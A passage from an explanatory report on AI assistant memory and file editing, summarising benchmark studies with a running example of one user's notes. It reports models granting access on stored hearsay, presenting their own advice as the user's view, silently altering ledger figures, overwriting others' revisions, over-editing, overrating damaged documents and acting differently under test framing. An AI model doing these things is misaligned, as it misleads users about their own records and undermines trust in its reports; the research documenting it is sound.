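| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 36.3 → 30.3 | 37.9 → 31.6 |
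| The agent must treat every note as unverified | 36.3 → 27.8 | 37.9 → 29.4 |
| Weak warning before the agent saves anything | 35.3 → 33.6 | 36.5 → 34.3 |
| Strong instruction not to save the claim | 35.3 → 29.3 | 36.5 → 29.9 |

The first three rows cover only questions in the same area as the claim, and the last two cover all questions, so the starting points differ. Runs in which MiniMax-M3 saved nothing failed 30.0% and 32.6% of the time, so the better remedies lowered the failure rate by about as much as the notes had raised it.

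Taking a claim back in conversation helped least of the three corrections. Asking the agent to fix the note worked better, but about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the files after two such requests, so the improvement can't have come mainly from deletion. Perhaps the agents kept the claims but qualified them. The strong instruction reduced the share of runs with a saved claim from about 23% to 14%, and fewer of the remaining notes overstated the claim.

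Treating every note as unverified gave the lowest failure rates, but Mao and colleagues did not measure how much useful memory the agent lost as a result. Such an agent may also treat an accurate record of a user's peanut allergy as uncertain.

### Confident wording and named sources

Alex Kwon, the independent researcher who tested models on wrong totals, also studied the harm distrust can do, in a second paper, *Manufactured Confidence* (2026). The paper uses an invented office where a model decides whether a colleague named Alice may open certain resources. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin and owner. The model can grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if Alice's clearance is unclear. Nobody should run access control from an assistant's memory, but the setting makes it easy to see when a model relies on a stored entry.

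In one experiment, someone mentions early in a session that Alice has become an admin, and the conversation then moves on. The remark was true at the time, but Alice is only a viewer again by the time she asks for access. Two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, processed the sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether to grant access. When the session also mentioned the demotion, both products recorded it, and the model did not wrongly grant any of 16 requests. When the demotion happened outside the session, the model wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0, which still held the entry "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

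Software cannot record a change it never received, but it can preserve the fact that the information began as someone's remark, which would give a later reader a reason to check. Kwon tested this with five sentences about Alice's promotion. Mem0 and LangMem turned all five into bare statements, while a simpler store kept each message verbatim, with its speaker. Mem0 dropped the markers of uncertainty from at least four of the five sentences with each of four extraction models, so the result did not depend on a particular model.

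Most of the five sentences that Kwon describes as hedged are only casual. "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" expresses no doubt. The test is therefore better evidence that the speaker gets lost than that hedges do. A smaller test of Zep, which stores facts as a graph, used real hedges. For twelve people, Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it turned rumors into flat facts in eleven of twelve cases. It also removed the speaker from all twelve claims that had one.

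Kwon then skipped the memory products and put the false entry directly into the prompts of five models, using seven wordings to see which part of the wording affected their responses.

| Wording of the false entry | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same claim, attributed to a user ("a user states") | 47–81% |
| The same claim, attributed to the "system of record" | 81% |
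| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0–40% |
| A hedged claim, attributed to a user ("a user thinks") | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0–1% |

The 81% reflects the mix of requests, and an official-sounding source could not have raised it because the models already granted everything that the false entry would have justified. It is in effect a ceiling. The second row is more informative, since a claim that only "a user states" deserves less trust than an established fact. That attribution clearly lowered the rate for only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a similar task about approving expenses, naming a source for a flat claim made no difference for any model.

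Some hedges are also weaker than others. Four of the five models acted on "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly as they did on the unhedged claim. In the explanations Kwon read, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 rewrote "reportedly an admin" as "an admin". Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out in 18 of 19 cases that nobody had verified the information, but granted the request anyway. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, largely discounted hearsay. For Maya's first note, this suggests that "maybe" is the most important word to keep in a summary, and that "according to Dr Osei" would not replace it.

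Adding a label to a flat claim did not work reliably. When Kwon marked the entry as unverified, wrong grants fell from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 33% for Haiku, but only to 71% for Llama 3.1, and not at all for GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5. The "uncertain" field in *MemGuard* is a label of this kind, so it may have little effect unless the software also uses it to change the wording.

Kwon's explanation is that a model can more easily ignore a label attached to a confident claim than doubt expressed in the claim itself. The distinction is not sharp, though, because the phrase "recorded but never verified" almost eliminated wrong grants and is not very different from a label. Developers would have to test their exact wording on the model they use.

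An explicit instruction to distrust the entry and escalate stopped all the wrong grants. But when Kwon repeated the test with a correct entry, the models still escalated every request. The general distrust that worked best for Mao and colleagues could have a similar drawback, though probably a smaller one, because their agents could often answer from general knowledge, while Kwon's had only the entry to rely on.

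Two other measures worked without making the model useless. Kwon gave three of the models a reliable staff directory to check the entry against, and they then decided every request correctly without escalating any. Maya's original note could serve as a similar second source, which is a reason to design memory that keeps the exact wording. Telling the extraction model to preserve hedges also helped. It reduced wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10%, and the model still acted normally on claims that the speaker had stated with confidence.

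These findings all come from one author and invented office scenarios, and most of the figures are based on fewer than a hundred decisions. Three of the five main models date from 2024. Kwon says the scenarios isolate a mechanism but do not show how often it causes trouble in real use.

### When memory leaves out the assistant's corrections

Many memory systems extract mainly what the user said, so if the assistant disagreed, its objection may never be stored. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences using 598 questions about science, medicine and everyday morality. For each question, language models simulated a conversation in which a user holds a mistaken view and the assistant politely corrects it. Another model then answered the question with either the whole conversation in its prompt or only the entries that Mem0, MemOS or Zep had extracted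 from it.

Let y⁰ be the model's answer without any history, y its answer with the history or the memories, ŷ the correct answer, and y* the wrong answer that the user's view supports. The measure is

S = P(y = y* | y⁰ = ŷ),

the share of originally correct answers that switch to the user's mistake. For GPT-5.2 on the moral questions, S was 5.7% with the whole conversation, 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. The same mistaken user did little harm as long as the model could also read the replies.

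In one conversation, a parent agreed that timely diaper changes matter for a baby's skin, but maintained that a short delay now and then was fine. Mem0 stored that the user "thinks it's okay to delay changing a diaper if the baby isn't crying", along with other signs of discomfort to look for. The entry omitted the parent's concession, and the model switched to the wrong answer. Although the entry named the user and included the word "thinks", the model still adopted the view, as in Kwon's experiments.

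Bensal and colleagues also varied the assistant's behavior. With Mem0, S was 43.7% when the assistant had agreed with the user and 42.1% when it had firmly objected, so the objection made almost no difference. With Zep, which keeps some of the assistant's statements, S fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the correction, S dropped to 6.9% with Mem0, because the user had now stated the correct view.

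Mao and colleagues found that taking a claim back in conversation did little good. Timing probably explains why their result differs from that of *Recalling Too Well*. In their tests the agent had already written its note when the user took the claim back, while in *Recalling Too Well* the user did so before Mem0 extracted anything. Kwon's result with Alice also fits this explanation, as both products recorded a demotion that came up in the same session.

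The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where S for GPT-5.2 rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on factual questions fell from 56.1% to 40.2% when Xiang and colleagues added mistaken memories, such as a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. When the views in memory were correct, models changed most of their originally wrong moral answers to correct ones.

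Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions reduced S on the moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Passing the assistant's messages to Mem0 as if the user had written them reduced it to 20.3%. Replacing the extracted entries with a summary of both sides reduced it the most, to 12.8%. The summaries were about as short as Mem0's entries, so their content mattered more than their length. They also did slightly better than Mem0 on a separate test of factual recall. But Bensal and colleagues had no method for updating the summaries and expect them to get worse as conversations accumulate.

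The second remedy improved the answers by making the record less faithful. In one conversation the user argued for breaking up by text message, and the assistant argued for doing it in person. Mem0 then recorded that the user "also believes breakups should be in person for respect and empathy". A test that scores only the answers would count this as an improvement. If Maya had discussed her third note with such an assistant and later asked what she had thought about quitting in March, it could present its own advice as her opinion.

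## How sequence and dates are lost, and outdated notes stay in force

An entry can quote Maya exactly, attribute the words to her and still mislead because it doesn't show when she said them. For example, an assistant might mention months later that she was thinking of quitting, without saying that this was in March.

### What a reader learns from the order

A later note can supersede an earlier one, and often only their order shows which is current. In Maya's notes, Tom owes £150 only because he paid £250 after the £400 loan. If the payment had come first, it would belong to an older debt and he would owe the full £400, even though the wording of the notes could be the same.

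The order also shows what a person knew at the time. Suppose Maya told a dentist on 10 February that she might be allergic to penicillin. Someone who has only the negative test result might think she had exaggerated, but she wrote that result down ten days after the visit.

Some notes make sense only when read after an earlier one. "Allergy test negative" can be understood to refer to penicillin only because it follows a note about a penicillin rash and a booked test. Archivists keep records in their creator's arrangement, known as original order, partly to preserve such connections.

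### How sorting and searching separate the notes

Suppose an assistant sorts Maya's notes by topic without changing their wording. The first mentions a drug, so it might go under "Medication", while the second goes under "Allergies" with the peanut note. Anyone who opens "Medication" then sees the suspected allergy but not the negative test that followed. Under "Allergies", the negative test seems to contradict the peanut note.

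Search by similarity can separate them too. The software turns the question q and each note d into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and scores each note by

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The model receives the k notes with the highest scores. Nothing in the formula refers to time. If Maya asks whether she can take penicillin, her first note will probably score highest, since it mentions both the drug and a reaction to it. Among six notes, the test result would probably make the top three. Among several thousand, a pharmacy receipt and an article about antibiotics could outrank a three-word note that names no drug, and the model would answer from a suspicion that the test had already settled.

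Retrieving more notes makes this less likely, but then their arrangement starts to matter. Software commonly lists the results by score. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, a paper for the language-processing conference EMNLP, tested a simple alternative. They cut long documents into passages of up to 100 tokens, retrieved the passages most similar to a question, and gave them to GPT-4o either by score or in the order of the original document. Both versions contained the same passages. These are the percentages of correct answers to 229 multiple-choice questions about documents averaging 184,000 tokens:

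| Tokens retrieved | Ordered by similarity | In document order |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| 5,000 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| 10,000 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| 20,000 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| 30,000 | 87.8 | 93.1 |
| 40,000 | 86.6 | 91.9 |

Keeping the passages in order made no real difference when there were few of them, but added about five points when there were many. On a second test, the documents had only 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, so a limit of 8,000 let in nearly everything. Shuffling still lowered accuracy. GPT-4o answered 85.9% of those questions correctly from the shuffled passages, 90.4% from the ordered ones and 91.2% from the untouched document.

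*In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (Yu, Xu and Akkiraju, 2024) had already proposed putting retrieved passages back in document order. Both papers concern long documents, whose passages depend on one another more than most private notes do, and Laitenberger and colleagues leave open whether the benefit extends to questions that draw on several documents. For notes like Maya's, the gain could be smaller because there is no continuous story, or larger because one note can cancel another. Restoring the order takes almost no work if the software has kept the dates, so it seems a sensible default even without a direct test.

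Chronological order can also mislead an assistant, because people sometimes mention old facts in later messages. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user prefers visual learning, then switches to reading, and later remarks that visual was an earlier choice and no longer current. When asked for the latest preference, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered "visual". In a follow-up that changed only the order of the messages, moving a remark explicitly about the past closer to the question raised Qwen's share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either position, so current assistants probably cope well when the user labels the old value this clearly.

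### Three dates for one note

The learning-style remark was the newest message but described the oldest state of affairs. To handle such cases, a memory system needs to distinguish the date of an event, the date when the person wrote about it, and the date when the assistant stored it. Database designers call the period in which a fact holds its valid time, and the moment a database records it the transaction time. Suppose Maya connects her notes to an assistant on 5 August:

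| Note | Date of the event | Date of writing | Date of storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash after penicillin | On or before 3 February | 3 February | 5 August |
| Payment from Tom | On or before 2 July | 2 July | 5 August |
| Peanut allergy | Start unknown, presumably continuing | Unknown | 5 August |

The software always has a storage date for each note, but all six notes have the same one, so a rule that the newest entry wins can't choose between them. If Maya later corrected a typo in the February note about the rash and the assistant stored it again, the suspected allergy would count as newer than the negative test.

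The meaning of phrases such as "this month" depends on when they were written. Maya wrote "Not deciding this month" in March, so it refers to March. If an assistant goes by the storage date instead, the note refers to August, and Maya appears to be putting off a decision that she last mentioned in the spring. Similarly, an assistant that reads "He says June" a year later could take it to mean the coming June and conclude that Tom still has time.

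The date a note was written can't replace the date of the event either. Maya may have had the rash at Christmas and mentioned it to Dr Osei weeks later. A doctor who wants to know which course of penicillin caused the rash needs to know when it occurred. The notes don't give that date, and an assistant writing an honest entry would say so.

### Old values that stay and old values that vanish

When something in a person's life changes, a memory system can keep the old value beside the new one without marking which is current. In *A-TMA*, Shi, Tang and Tung (2026) use the term "ghost memory" for the result, in which the model receives old facts, current facts and notes about the change mixed together. In their example, a former address correctly answers where someone used to live, but not where to send a package.

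A system can avoid this by overwriting the old value, but then it loses the history. If "no penicillin allergy" replaces "possible penicillin allergy", the assistant gives the right answer about the test but has no record of the rash, which Maya's next doctor might want to hear about.

Their July 2026 paper includes a benchmark with 10 user profiles and 800 questions, some about the present and some about the past. The benchmark scores storage, retrieval and answering separately. A-TMA is an add-on for existing memory systems. It keeps superseded facts and labels them. The table gives some of the results in percent. "Conflict" and "fact" are the benchmark's two groups of questions.

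| System | Old and new value both in memory | Retrieved evidence fits the question | Correct, conflict questions | Correct, fact questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0.7 | 30.2 | 25.8 | 11.7 |
| InsideOut | 100 | 23.9 | 17.5 | 6.0 |
| InsideOut with A-TMA | 100 | 84.8 | 68.0 | 64.5 |
| Graphiti/Zep | 100 | 71.1 | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Graphiti/Zep with A-TMA | 100 | 80.9 | 72.0 | 55.0 |
| A-Mem | 100 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 76.2 |
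| A-Mem with A-TMA | 100 | 92.5 | 86.0 | 77.5 |

Mem0 almost never held both values. Overwriting may explain this, but HaluMem showed that Mem0 also fails to store more than half of what it should, so some of the missing values may never have been stored. Zep kept both values every time and found suitable evidence for 71% of questions, yet it got fewer than half of the conflict questions right.

A-TMA gives each record a status, such as active or superseded. When a new record j replaces an old record i, the software sets

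s_i ← superseded, s_j ← active,

and links the two in both directions. A set of rules then looks for words in the question that point to the present, the past or a change. The answering model sees each record with a label such as "current memory" or "historical memory", plus an instruction to follow the period that the question asks about. For Maya, the test result would supersede the suspicion, and a question about why she had the test could still lead back to the rash. Two facts can also both stay active, which is what should happen to the negative test and the peanut allergy. That depends on a language model recognizing that the two notes concern different substances.

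The labels raised Zep's score by 24 points on conflict questions and lowered it by about two on fact questions. A-Mem, which already did well, gained less. On LoCoMo, the older test of long conversations, Zep's answers to questions about time shared more words with the reference answers after A-TMA was added, but the share that a judging model marked correct fell from 37.1% to 31.8%. Shi and colleagues used a very small model, with 3 billion parameters, to write the answers. A stronger model might identify the current fact from dates alone, so the labels could matter less in a commercial assistant.

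### Changes that nobody states

Such labels help only if the software detects that something has changed. Suppose Maya writes in September, "First week at the new place. Can't remember anyone's name." Her March note about quitting is now out of date, even though she hasn't said that she left her old job and the two notes don't contradict each other.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict. In their notation, an old message supports the belief that some attribute a of the user has the value v_o(a). A later message m_n conflicts with it implicitly if

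m_n ⊨_K ¬v_o(a),

which means that m_n together with ordinary knowledge K rules the old value out, and if nobody has said outright that the old value no longer holds. Sometimes both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle signs a lease and sets up utilities in Portland. In other cases the change has a knock-on effect. A user who cycles to work breaks a leg playing basketball, and the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes.

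The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, which language models generated and human experts reviewed and edited. Each is embedded in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation and comes with three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle that the user rides every day. The third is a practical request, such as a commuting plan for the week, that mentions neither fact. The table gives percentages in pairs, the first for conflicts within one attribute and the second for knock-on effects.

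| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
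| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually recognized the change when asked about it, mostly went along with a question that assumed it hadn't happened. People often build assumptions into their questions. If Maya asks in October for help explaining to her manager why she wants to leave, she may mean the new manager, but an assistant with only the March note would have no reason to check which one she means.

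For direct questions, LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in this test, included the new evidence among its 20 retrieved entries in 77.5% of cases. But it ranked the old evidence first in 88.2% of cases and the new evidence first in 5.2%. Similarity search probably explains much of this, since a question about cycling is more similar to a message about cycling than to one about a broken leg. For practical requests, which don't name the old fact, the old evidence ranked first in 25.5% of cases and the new evidence in 20.2%, yet 78.6% of the answers still failed when the new evidence had been retrieved.

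LightMem could also have fixed the problem earlier. When new evidence arrived, the three stored entries it looked up for comparison included the old evidence 60.5% of the time. It flagged the old entry as needing an update in only 3.3% of those cases.

CUPMEM, a prototype by the same team, makes that judgment more deliberately. It files entries under fixed topics and, when new information arrives, searches the same topic and any others it might affect. A model then decides whether each older entry still holds, is outdated, has a replacement or has become uncertain. After Maya's September message, such a system could mark the thought of quitting as outdated and the commute details as uncertain, without guessing at the new route. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from direct questions and false assumptions. It was better at retiring old facts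 than at using new ones, and it stayed well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on practical requests.

Chao and colleagues designed both the test and the winning system, although they say they fixed the list of topics independently of the test. Some of the expected inferences are also shaky. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after a spell of dry heat. The model is expected to conclude that the user has left Portland, but the user might be on holiday. An assistant that stored "no longer lives in Portland" would go beyond the source records.

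The problem is greater with tastes, because an event rarely settles them. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated 360 users over six months each. One of them likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct advice without saying so. The benchmark has 4,245 questions with five possible answers each, and when a preference has changed, one wrong answer usually reflects the old preference. If mistakes were random, that answer would make up 25% of them, but its share was higher for all 25 models. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

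Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so the length of the history alone does not explain the models' errors. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the two models' accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

It is less clear that the models should have guessed the change. A new chief executive might well still enjoy Socratic discussion, and only some of the simulated histories contain later hints of the new taste. Li and colleagues also studied 160 real people, who over 13 weeks named upcoming events in their lives and rated six preferences that each event might affect, before and after it. Of 470 events, 17.5% moved two to five of the six ratings by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that assumed large changes in taste after every new job or move would therefore usually be wrong.

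A study reported in December 2026 compared models with people on this kind of inference. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) gives a secondhand account of it, written by Claude Sonnet 5.5 for a site with little human supervision. According to this account, the study tested nine models on 27,720 items. The models were nearly perfect when the user said outright that a preference had changed. When an event implied the change, they got 2.2% to 13.3% right, significantly below chance, while people got 93.3%. On the strictly unambiguous items, people still got 90.0% and the models 2.2%, so ambiguity doesn't explain the difference.

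Barlark rules out long context as the cause and reports that more computing time for reasoning did not solve the problem. When the models' written reasoning was scored without knowledge of their final answers, models that had correctly worked out what the event meant for the user were no more likely to act on it.

Framing the task as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation had a far larger effect, raising accuracy by 52 points. Added to the best score of 13.3%, that would give about 65%, still well below the human figure. But the gain suggests that the very low scores partly reflect how models behave in a test, where they may treat the user's first statement as a rule to follow. HorizonBench, which also uses multiple-choice questions, could understate everyday performance for the same reason. With the conversational framing, however, the models also began to override preferences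 that users had stated explicitly.

Barlark's article does not name the models, describe the items in detail or explain who the human participants were, so its figures deserve less weight than those from STALE and HorizonBench. HorizonBench does support the finding that models handle a stated change better than an implied one. How often an assistant should act on an implied change is harder to settle and depends on what the event rules out. Maya's new workplace makes the note "leaning towards quitting" obsolete almost by definition, but doesn't show whether she still likes short emails. The assistant could record the new job with its date, leave the email preference unchanged, and ask her about it if it matters.

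### When grouping by topic helps

For many purposes the owner is better off with notes grouped by topic. Maya's two notes about Tom are seven weeks apart, and in a real collection there might be a hundred others between them. Someone has to read the two together to see that £150 is missing. Before a doctor's appointment, a list of the past year's health notes is more useful than all the notes from that year. CUPMEM also depends on grouping, because it uses topics to find older entries that a new one may affect.

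Grouping is safest for independent notes, such as recipes or gift ideas. Where one note can supersede or explain another, the assistant should keep the group in date order and show the dates. The group should also be broad enough to hold the whole sequence, so that the rash, the booking and the test result stay together.

An undated note needs more care. If Maya's peanut note originally stood between two notes from 2019, its position would be the best clue to its age, and perhaps the only one. An assistant that groups the notes by topic may destroy that clue unless it leaves the originals in place and makes a separate list.

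## What happens when an assistant reorganizes or edits the files themselves

A mistake in a separate overview doesn't change the notes behind it. If the overview says that Tom has repaid the loan, Maya's notes of 14 May and 2 July still show that he paid only part of it, and anyone who compares them will find the mistake. But if the assistant tidies the notes themselves and changes "Tom paid 250" to "Tom paid 350", the altered note becomes the source record. A later summary that puts the debt at £50 would then pass any faithfulness test that compares it with the current notes.

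Only evidence from elsewhere, such as a bank statement, Tom's own memory or an older copy of the file, could then reveal the error. For many private notes, such as one saying that Maya was leaning towards quitting in March, no such evidence exists. Gemini Spark and Claude already have enough access to users' files to do this damage.

### Rewriting a file or changing one line

Suppose Maya keeps all six notes in one file and asks an assistant to correct the spelling of Dr Osei's name. The assistant can regenerate the document, meaning the model writes out the whole file with the correction and software saves it over the old version. A language model produces text one token at a time, so it has to write even the lines it is only copying. It usually copies correctly, but when it rewrites "Tom paid 250", it may add a pound sign or change the number.

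In a targeted edit, the model writes only the old fragment and its replacement, and ordinary software makes the swap. The model doesn't regenerate the rest of the file, so it can't miscopy it. Targeted edits also require less output. *LEDGER* (2026), a paper on editing long documents, points out that the output needed to regenerate a whole document grows with its length, however small the change.

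Regeneration can also erase changes that someone else makes while the assistant is working. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant changing a paper's title while a co-author revises a section of the same file. The assistant writes back the full text it read earlier, and the revision disappears. There is no sign of the loss, because the title is correct and the document still compiles. Maya could lose a note the same way if she added it on her phone while an assistant was reformatting the file.

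Their experiment shows that targeted edits need supervision too. Three small models each attempted 30 editing tasks on scientific documents twice, and the researchers introduced a controlled fault before each edit took effect. Replacing the whole file saved no faults to the files but completed only 8 of 179 attempts. Two kinds of unsupervised targeted edit completed 46 and 57 of 180 attempts, and saved 132 and 120 of the faults. The best method completed 161 of 180 and saved none, using a contract, fixed before the edit, that lists which files may change, how many lines may change, and which passages must stay the same word for word. For the doctor's name, a contract could allow one changed line and require "£400", "250" and "Severe peanut allergy" to stay as they are. Because the researchers planted the faults, the figures don't show how often models cause such damage on their own.

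A model can also change more than it should when making a targeted edit. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave models broken programs for which the smallest repair was known. Many models fixed the fault but rewrote much more than necessary. GPT-5.5 High repaired 82% of the programs, but its unnecessary changes were over four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7's. Programmers can run tests to check whether an unnecessary change broke anything, but Maya has no such tests for her notes.

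Models editing scientific manuscripts can also miss changes they should make. *EditPropBench* (2026) changed a fact in a manuscript and checked whether models also updated the sentences that depended on it. The best of five systems missed roughly 30% of the hard cases. In personal records, it is less clear that an editor should update dependent sentences. If Maya corrects the loan to £450, a running balance should change with it, but a dated note saying "Tom still owes 150" records what she believed that day.

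### How DELEGATE-52 measures the damage

One miscopied line in a long file may not matter much, but errors can add up when people ask for many edits to the same document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, family trees, subtitles, music notation and Python code. Its 310 test cases use real documents from the internet, most of them a few pages long. Each case includes five to ten editing tasks and some related files that the tasks don't require.

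A test of editing normally needs a correct version of every edited document, which is expensive to produce. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only reversible edits. In one task, the model splits the ledger of the nonprofit Hack Club into a separate file for each category of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error. Other tasks include converting the same ledger's amounts to euros and splitting the ledger by the person reimbursed.

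Some rearrangements can't be reversed because they destroy the original order, so the instructions often tell the model to save that order to a separate file first. An assistant sorting Maya's notes could do the same, which would keep a record of where the undated peanut note was.

Let s be the original document, x→ the instruction for the edit and x← the instruction for reversing it. The model M produces

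t = M(s; x→), then ŝ = M(t; x←).

A similarity function sim(s, ŝ) compares the reconstructed document with the original and gives a score from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote a separate one for each kind of document. For recipes, software extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them at 40%, 40% and 20%. Writing 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms costs nothing, but changing 200 grams to 800 does. Each round trip takes two interactions with the model, so the reconstruction score after k interactions is

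RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝ_{k/2}),

where ŝ_{k/2} is the document after k/2 round trips. The main experiment chained ten round trips, for 20 interactions.

The team also tried simpler scoring methods, including asking GPT 5.4 to rate how closely two versions matched in meaning. On the harder examples, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the specialized scores. Models judging damaged documents tended to rate them too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals, so an assistant's assurance that it has changed nothing important is weak evidence.

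### A round trip with Tom's loan

Maya's notes about Tom make a ledger with two entries.

| Date | Entry | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Lent Tom. He says June. | £400 |
| 2 July | Tom paid. | 250 |

Suppose a user's ledger records 400 lent to Tom and 250 repaid. She asks an assistant to split it into "money out" and "money in", and later to merge the two files by date. The assistant regenerates the text both times, and in one of those steps 250 becomes 350. The merged ledger has both entries in the right order with the right dates, but if both amounts are in pounds, it now shows Tom owing £50 instead of £150.

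A simple similarity function could count how many of the six cells are unchanged. Five are, so RS@2 = 5/6, or about 83%, even though the one changed cell erases two thirds of the remaining debt. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about bookkeeping, where "a single dropped or mis-copied value silently corrupts the outcome."

Suppose a second round trip introduces no new errors. The model copies 350 both times, and the score stays at 83% because the benchmark always compares the result with the first version. A check against only the previous version would show a perfect match. Maya could make the more useful comparison only if she had kept the original ledger.

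### How much the models lost

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost an average of about 25% of the content over 20 interactions. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. The table shows reconstruction scores for five of the models, in percent. A large loss is a drop of at least ten points in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large loss by the end |
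|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

Models often completed one round trip almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in the next, so individual documents rarely showed the steady decline seen in the averages. These large losses account for over 80% of the total damage, though most Gemini 3.1 Pro runs had none. A user who carefully checks the first few edits and finds them correct therefore has little assurance about later ones. Early scores can also be a poor guide to how models will compare later. Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 were nearly level after two interactions, but Kimi finished at 64.1% and GPT 5 at 48.3%.

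The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered content without removing it. The best models' errors are harder to spot because a wrong digit doesn't shorten a ledger the way a missing entry does.

Scores depended heavily on the type of document. Laban and colleagues treat a score of at least 98% after 20 interactions as the threshold for trusting a model with such work. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models reached it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models did worse on natural-language documents such as recipes and fiction, which are closer to a person's notes. They also did worse at splitting, merging or classifying a whole document than at making local changes to the text, and those whole-document tasks are much of what people mean when they ask an assistant to organize their files.

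### Tools, longer documents and unrelated files

In the main experiment, models had to write out every edited file in full. Laban and colleagues also varied the conditions, with these results for GPT 5.4, in percent. The two rows on document size come from a separate set of runs, so they are comparable only with each other.

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3 | 71.5 |
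| With tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Without unrelated files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| Document of 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Document of 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

All four models tested with tools scored lower than they did without them, by about six points on average, even though they could read files, write files and run code, and so could have moved text without rewriting it. One reason is that using tools gave the models two to five times as much text to read. Another is that they often didn't use the tools to avoid rewriting. GPT 5.4 ran code for 45% of its edits and wrote out the files directly for 49%. GPT 4.1, whose score fell more, ran code for only 10%.

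In a Hacker News discussion of *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison objected that reading a file and writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". He is right about the file-writing tool but overlooks the option of running code. The experiment shows that access to tools doesn't guarantee careful edits, but it is much weaker evidence about an assistant whose software enforces them. For the ledger, the model could decide only which category each line belongs to, and a short program could then move the lines without retyping them. The model might still put a payment in the wrong file, but the amount wouldn't change.

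Scores were lower for longer documents, and the gap grew with more interactions. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after twenty. Unrelated files had a similar effect. Removing them barely changed the four compared models' scores at first, but raised those scores by two to eight points by the end. Personal folders usually contain many files unrelated to the task, so an assistant should probably open only the ones it needs.

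The losses continued past 20 interactions. When the team repeated the edits up to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 fell below 60%, although it declined more slowly than at the start.

### What the scores leave out

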